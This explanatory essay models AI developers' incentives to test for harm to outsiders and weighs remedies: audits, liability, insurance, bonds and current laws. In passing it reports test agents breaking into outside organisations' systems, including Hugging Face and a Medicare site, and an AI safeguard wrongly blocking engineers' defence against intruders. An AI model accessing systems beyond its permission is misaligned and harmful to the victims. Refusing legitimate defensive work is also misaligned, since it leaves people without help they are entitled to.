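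The attack also showed how safeguards that protect outsiders can drive away a customer. The Indian Express reports that Hugging Face's engineers first tried to use Anthropic's AI against the intruders, but its safeguards mistakenly treated their request as one for help with carrying out an attack and blocked it. The engineers switched to an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese company, which worked. Loosening those safeguards would have pleased this customer but also helped real attackers.

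The harm in this case came from a test that OpenAI ran, not one it skipped. The invented developer can allow for this by subtracting the risk that a test creates from the risk that it removes. If testing lowers the chance of a serious failure after release by 2 percentage points but has a 0.5% chance of causing an equally costly failure itself, the net reduction in risk is 1.5 points, worth $75 million. If the chance of the test causing such a failure is above 0.8%, the developer would do better not to test. A developer that saves money by isolating its test environment less well therefore has less reason to test.

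Customers may also judge a failure in testing less harshly than one in a product they use. They could reasonably think that OpenAI had learned something about a dangerous model before selling it, but they could also wonder what else had escaped from its test environment. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how customers would react if OpenAI released a model without testing it and the model then attacked somebody.

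### Revenue after the July disclosures

OpenAI doesn't publish monthly accounts, so outsiders can't compare its revenue just before and just after the attack. It reportedly took in about $10 billion from July to September, and the attack came in the second week of that period. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in those months relative to OpenAI. That makes a mass departure of OpenAI's customers unlikely.

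Rising revenue doesn't prove that OpenAI lost no customers, because growth can hide the loss. Suppose a developer takes in $7.5 billion one quarter and would have taken in 40% more, or $10.5 billion, the next. If a failure drives away a tenth of its business, it takes in $9.45 billion, which is still a rise of 26%. If the failure drives away only 2%, revenue rises by 37%, and nobody could detect the loss from the accounts.

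Anthropic's figures have the same problem in reverse. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during evaluations. Its revenue still rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to about $17 billion in the third, two months of which came after the disclosure. But growth slowed sharply. At the second quarter's growth rate, third-quarter revenue would have reached $28 billion.

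Customers alarmed by the break-ins could account for part of that difference, but Mowshowitz blames mainly the weaker models and doesn't mention the break-ins when he explains the slowdown. He does mention problems with how long one Anthropic model keeps data, which is a safety matter of a sort, though it concerns the customers' own data.

Comparing the two companies is a poor way to test whether customers chose a developer by how it treated outsiders. OpenAI's attack had made headlines around the world, which would have made it an unlikely choice for customers who cared about this. But both companies had disclosed attacks within ten days, so a customer who wanted to punish one by moving to the other would have found little difference between them.

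## Raising the cost of skipping: audits, liability, insurance and bonds

Customers give the invented developer little reason to test for harm to outsiders. The bond is worth $10 million in that case and skipping gains $60 million, so somebody else has to add at least $50 million to the expected cost of skipping. Courts can do this by awarding damages after a failure. Regulators and large customers can also penalise the skipping itself, which adds a term to the condition. The developer then tests if

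*S* ≤ *q*(*dLV* + *D*) + *aF*

where *a* is the chance that outsiders discover the skipped tests and *F* is what that discovery costs the developer.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and disclosure | Raise *a* | Nobody reacts, or the auditor depends on the developer for its income |
| Fines for skipping | Raise *F* | The fine is too small |
| Liability | Raises *D* | Victims can't prove their case, or the developer can't pay |
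| Compulsory insurance | Turns *D* into a premium paid in advance | The insurer can't tell who tests, or excludes the worst harm |
| Posted bond | Sets the money for *F* or *D* aside in advance | Somebody has to decide when the developer forfeits it |

### Penalties that don't wait for a failure

Suppose an auditor has an 80% chance of discovering that the developer skipped its tests, and discovery costs the developer 1% of its $50 billion in future profits. The expected loss is $400 million, more than six times what the developer gains by skipping them. Even a 12% chance of discovery would cancel out the gain.

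Audits deter skipping much more than reputation does because failures are rare. Skipping the tests causes an extra failure about 2% of the time, and half of those failures go untraced, so the developer loses business over it about 1% of the time. An auditor would catch the skipping 80% of the time. The penalty also deters managers who are sure their model is safe, because the expected penalty, *aF*, doesn't depend on *q*, the chance that skipping causes an extra failure.

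If the auditor also wrongly accused 5% of careful developers, a developer that ran its tests would expect to lose $25 million. The incentive to test would then fall from $400 million to $375 million, which is still plenty.

The 1% in the example is harder to defend. A bank that learns its supplier skipped the biology tests has no more reason to leave, and if nobody else reacts either, *F* is zero and the audit deters nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require audits of the AI companies they buy from, with particularly strong requirements in areas such as health and defence. If government contracts supplied 5% of the developer's profit, losing them for a year would cost it about $500 million, the same 1%. A regulator could also fine the developer that amount, whether or not any customers left.

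The 80% is optimistic for now. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies more on what it is told, and at the highest it can rule out serious deception by the company. They describe the first level as the peak of current practice and the second as a near-term goal for leading developers, and say the top two aren't yet feasible. An auditor who depends on the company's own account would probably notice a missing test but could easily overlook one that the company cut short.

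Developers can also satisfy an audit without testing thoroughly. If the auditor checks only that a biology test took place, the developer can run a weak one for $5 million and keep the other $55 million. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. They also want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally. This matters because OpenAI was running agents internally when they broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare site.

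### When developers choose and pay their auditors

Several American proposals would have the state license private organisations, or verifiers, to certify AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a law enacted in spring 2026 that creates a pilot scheme of up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a developer in court without fully shielding it. A lenient verifier in Connecticut would therefore lower *D* as well as *a*.

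An auditor has a reputation to protect, but this reputational bond is too weak for the same reasons as the developer's. Suppose an auditor has five clients, each worth $10 million to it in future profits, and discovers that one has skipped its tests. If it reports this, the client hires another auditor and it loses $10 million. If it keeps quiet, it gets into trouble only if the model fails (a 3% chance) and people trace the failure to the skipped tests (a 50% chance). Even if it then lost all five clients, its expected loss from keeping quiet would be $750,000.

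If auditors like this one reported only one in twenty skipped tests, the expected penalty would fall from $400 million to $25 million, and the developer would skip the tests.

Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties to developers, standardise their contract terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation, like the one that oversees auditors of American listed companies. In the example, this body would have to catch nearly one in five silent auditors before reporting problems became more profitable than staying silent. It would be simpler for a regulator to assign auditors to developers and pay them from a levy on the industry, because a strict auditor would then have no client to lose.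 But the regulator would have to be competent enough to pick good auditors.

### What damages have to reach

Testing prevents a failure only 2% of the time, so damages must average $2.5 billion per failure to add $50 million to the expected cost of skipping. That average includes failures for which nobody sues, so if one failure in ten leads to a payout, the average payout must be $25 billion, which is all of the developer's cash and chips.

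Payouts may well be that rare. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a victim has to show how the developer's conduct led to the injury, and that somebody whose bank login a criminal steals may never learn that AI was involved. A court may also decide that the developer couldn't have foreseen the crime. Judges sometimes limit damages simply because the sum is enormous. Most claims settle before judgment, and the rest can take years or even decades. At a 10% discount rate, $2.5 billion payable in ten years is worth about $960 million today. (Slow cases do have one advantage, since the prospect of years in court can frighten a company by itself.)

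A developer's liability depends on the standard that courts apply. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, while under negligence it pays only if it didn't. OpenAI faces about a dozen lawsuits over harm that people attribute to ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Victims would then have to prove that the developer was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

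That is worse for victims, but it could give the developer a stronger reason to test. Under strict liability, testing lowers the chance of paying damages from 3% to 1%. Under negligence, a developer that ran the tests a careful company would run owes nothing, so testing lowers the chance from 3% to zero. Average damages of $1.67 billion are then enough. This assumes that courts can tell which tests a careful company would have run and that victims can prove the developer skipped them.

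In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main standard for AI but would make it easier to prove. He argues that if a model does something that closely resembles a crime, the victim should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Axios quotes another law professor, Anat Lior, making a similar point that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. Ramakrishnan still doesn't think courts are enough, partly because developers may prefer not to know about risks they could be sued over, and he concludes that oversight before harm occurs is urgently needed.

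Developers can also pass liability on to their customers. Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, complains that they routinely use contracts to shift it to businesses that have little ability to test the model. Its model legislation would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. If customers paid four-fifths of the damages, awards would have to average $12.5 billion for the developer's share to reach $2.5 billion.

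### Whether customers need to sue as well

In the base case, where failures hurt customers, the bond already outweighs the gain from skipping tests. Damages would therefore not change the developer's decision, but they would add substantial legal fees.

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that the case for product liability is weak where market forces and regulation are strong. Liability can make products safer, raise their prices to reflect their risks and compensate people they injure. But buyers already avoid products they believe to be dangerous, regulators already set safety standards, and insurance already pays for many injuries, so liability's benefit is only what it adds to these. For several widely sold products that researchers had studied, Polinsky and Shavell found no measurable gain in safety from liability. Getting one dollar to a victim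 also costs, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses.

AI models are widely sold, and widely sold products attract attention from buyers and regulators, which should help. This argument works well enough for an agent that deletes a customer's records, but badly for slightly worse health advice, which patients can't detect. Regulation of AI is also still limited. Polinsky and Shavell also say that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, so their scepticism about liability doesn't apply to the $50 million shortfall.

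Polinsky and Shavell drew a reply in the same journal from Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), two law professors known for the view that tort law exists partly so that injured people can hold whoever wronged them to account. Polinsky and Shavell deliberately leave fairness out of their comparison, so a reader who shares that view will think they have undercounted the benefits. This objection doesn't settle how much liability deters, which depends on whether the developer was already careful. For AI, there is hardly any evidence yet.

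### When the harm exceeds what a developer can pay

Damages, like the reputational bond, have a ceiling. Economists and lawyers call people judgment-proof if they can't pay the full damages for harm they have caused. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, and who takes only as much care as a $30,000 accident would justify.

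In Shavell's model, people with very few assets take no care under strict liability, and care then rises with assets. Under negligence, care jumps to the proper level while people's assets are still too small to cover the harm.

A hypothetical small AI developer has no reputation to lose and $2.5 billion in assets, and its model could do $10 billion of damage. Testing costs it $60 million and lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1%, which is worth $200 million to society. The developer can't lose more than its assets, so under strict liability testing saves it an expected $50 million (2% of $2.5 billion), and it skips the tests. Under negligence, a developer that tests owes nothing, so testing saves it an expected $75 million (3% of $2.5 billion), and it runs them. A developer with $1.5 billion in assets would skip the tests under either rule.

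One response is to make companies pay more than the actual harm for accidents they can afford to cover. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) models products such as self-driving cars, which cause ordinary accidents but might also cause a disaster too large for full liability to be practical. The version published in The Economic Journal in 2026 finds that raising liability for ordinary losses above the actual harm can leave society better off, even if it reduces spending on research. The higher liability makes companies less eager to give their products too much autonomy. A well-designed liability rule can also produce the right amount of research when the research makes the product safer in general.

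The rule can't do this for research aimed only at preventing disasters, probably because such research leaves the number of ordinary accidents, and so the company's bill, unchanged. Many of the tests in developers' safety policies are also aimed only at disasters. Testing whether a model will help with pathogens, for example, does nothing about wrong answers or crashed programs. Chen and Hua find that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better than the rule.

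An essay in Noema proposes a surcharge that might get around this problem. If an AI system does a modest amount of harm but could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the risk. Suppose an incident does $10 million of damage and had a 1% chance of doing $100 billion. The developer would owe an extra $1 billion, which it could pay, and research that makes disasters less likely would reduce the bill. But someone would have to persuade a court that the chance was 1%, and if it was really 0.01%, the surcharge should be only $10 million.

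*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay all the damages it owes, the other frontier developers cover the remainder, with riskier developers paying more. The scheme is modeled on the funds through which American insurers cover the obligations of a failed insurer.

Suppose a disaster would do $200 billion of damage. The responsible developer could pay only $75 billion, and its four rivals would have to pay the other $125 billion. Tests costing $60 million would lower the chance of the disaster by 0.05 percentage points. They would save the developer an expected $37.5 million, which is less than they cost, so it would skip them. But they would also save the rivals an expected $62.5 million in total. The rivals could pay the developer the missing $22.5 million and still gain $40 million.

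Friedman expects rivals to use this sort of leverage to agree on safety practices, outside audits and shared safety tools, and he suggests exempting such agreements from competition law. He admits that the scheme achieves little if courts rarely find developers liable. Because developers may also become careless if others will pay, he would normally make them spend everything they have first. A $200 billion disaster could also destroy investors' confidence in every AI company at once, and the rivals might then be unable to pay their share.

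### What insurers would enforce and what they would exclude

Insurance can strengthen or remove the incentive to test, depending on whether the insurer can check the developer's testing. Suppose the invented developer buys $5 billion of cover, and every failure leads to a claim for the full amount. An insurer that can check needs a premium of $150 million if the developer skips the tests and $50 million if it runs them. The $100 million discount easily covers the shortfall. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge the same premium either way, so a developer that skips the tests keeps its $60 million and the insurer pays when the model fails.

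Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety if insurers can observe how careful a company is and to weaken it if they can't. An alternative is to require companies to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause, but either rule may shut out small companies whose work is worthwhile.

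AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance to privately hired verifiers because insurers put their own capital at risk. The auditor who ignored skipped tests expected to lose only $750,000, whereas an insurer with $5 billion of cover outstanding would expect to lose $100 million if it set premiums as though skipped tests had been done. Insurance can also offset managers' overconfidence. If the insurer thinks testing lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, a developer that tests gets the full discount even if its managers think testing is pointless.

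Developers have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. Someone with $30,000 who insured against $100,000 of harm would spend 70% of the premium covering the $70,000 he could never have paid himself. In Shavell's 1986 model, a person who doesn't mind risk never buys the insurance. Large companies usually mind risk less than people do.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, asks when insurers reduce harm despite making their customers less afraid of it. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, make customers pay the first part of any loss, inspect them, and refuse claims from those who broke the policy's terms. They sometimes fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules. But some insurers have underpriced policies to win business, and some have encouraged customers to meet requirements only on paper or hide information.

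Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where the market helps least. He thinks governments would have to require it, and favours a single specialised insurer to cover a few large developers for catastrophes, ideally one that those developers own jointly. He would also forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, so that a developer using one would pay the premium to itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in the answer, although that company didn't fund the research.

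His earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), draws on nuclear power to argue that developers should bear more of the liability as their models become more autonomous, because the businesses using them can do less to prevent accidents. But Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that stricter liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises the cost of insuring them against injury by more than the extra safety is worth.

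Without a requirement, insurers are likely to exclude the same harm that customers ignore. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) gives two reasons why nobody can currently buy liability insurance for an extreme AI catastrophe. Insurers have no stable record of past losses for setting premiums, and a single disaster could exceed one insurer's capital and strain even reinsurers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly, one way or the other, on insurers' pending requests about excluding AI risks.

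An insurer can estimate how often AI agents delete records, and could require developers to test for that. It would rather not cover harm from a pathogen made with an AI's help at all. Without intervention, insurance would therefore encourage much the same tests that developers already have a reputational reason to run.

### Bonds in cash

A developer posts a bond by depositing money with a regulator or custodian, and loses that money if it breaks the terms. Unlike a reputational bond, which exists only as long as customers would leave, the deposit can be lost whether or not customers care. A posted bond also works when a company is close to ruin or expects no future business, because the company has already handed over the money.

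How much the developer has to deposit depends on what triggers the loss. If the developer forfeits the deposit when an auditor finds skipped tests, and the auditor has an 80% chance of finding them, $62.5 million is enough to close the $50 million gap. If the developer forfeits it only after a traced failure, the deposit has to be $5 billion, because skipping tests raises the chance of such a failure by only one percentage point. The smaller deposit would cost the developer less than $4 million a year in lost earnings if the money would earn 10% in the business and earns 4% with the custodian.

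Someone has to define adequate testing and check that it was done, so a deposit that depends on testing is only as reliable as the auditor. The deposit also has to grow with the developer's gain from skipping tests. If skipping raised the developer's chance of winning a decisive race by enough to be worth another $500 million, the deposit would have to be about $690 million.

A catastrophe bond puts investors' money at risk rather than the developer's. In the AI Frontiers proposal, investors pay money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined disaster happens, the entity uses some or all of the investors' money for compensation. Otherwise, they get it back. The trigger might be a court's decision, which is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be a quicker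 trigger but might not mean that a catastrophe has occurred.

The developer has no deposit to lose, so its incentive to test comes from the yearly payment, which would fall if independent assessors rated it safer. AI Frontiers estimates that investors in the bonds would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would ask for a return of 10–14% a year because nobody knows the true risk. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350–500 million of compensation.

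At that size, the bonds would barely deter developers from skipping tests. Even if careful developers paid nothing and careless ones paid the whole $10 million, the difference would be a sixth of what the invented developer gains by skipping the tests for one release. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow about tenfold within years. A careful developer might then save tens of millions of dollars a year, enough to start influencing its decision. The bonds might provide useful information sooner. If investors refuse to buy them at a plausible price, they probably think a catastrophe is more likely than developers and regulators have assumed.

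### The duties in force

The European Union has the strongest rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report incidents and evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. Axios reported in August 2026 that the EU had begun enforcing the Act, although its rules for high-risk uses of AI are still to come. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The invented developer could owe up to $900 million, so a 6% chance of the maximum fine would close the $50 million gap. Nobody yet knows how close to the maximum the EU's fines will be.

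A separate EU directive on product liability, due to apply from December 2026, makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. *New product liability in the Age of AI* (de Boiscuillé, 2026) argues that the reform brings AI within product liability but does too little to ensure that victims get paid.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. A developer that gains $60 million by skipping its tests could pay the maximum penalty many times and still profit. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The FRONTIER Act, which was still a bill in Congress when AI Frontiers described it, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

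Breaking these laws can also make a developer more likely to lose a lawsuit. van der Merwe and colleagues explain that judges often treat the breach of a safety law as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A developer that ignored its published framework might pay California $1 million and then lose a lawsuit for far more.

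The same may apply to promises that no regulator can enforce. In September 2026 six large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The government can't fine a company for breaking it, but courts treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. If most of the signatories do hire outside auditors, one that doesn't may have trouble explaining why to a jury.
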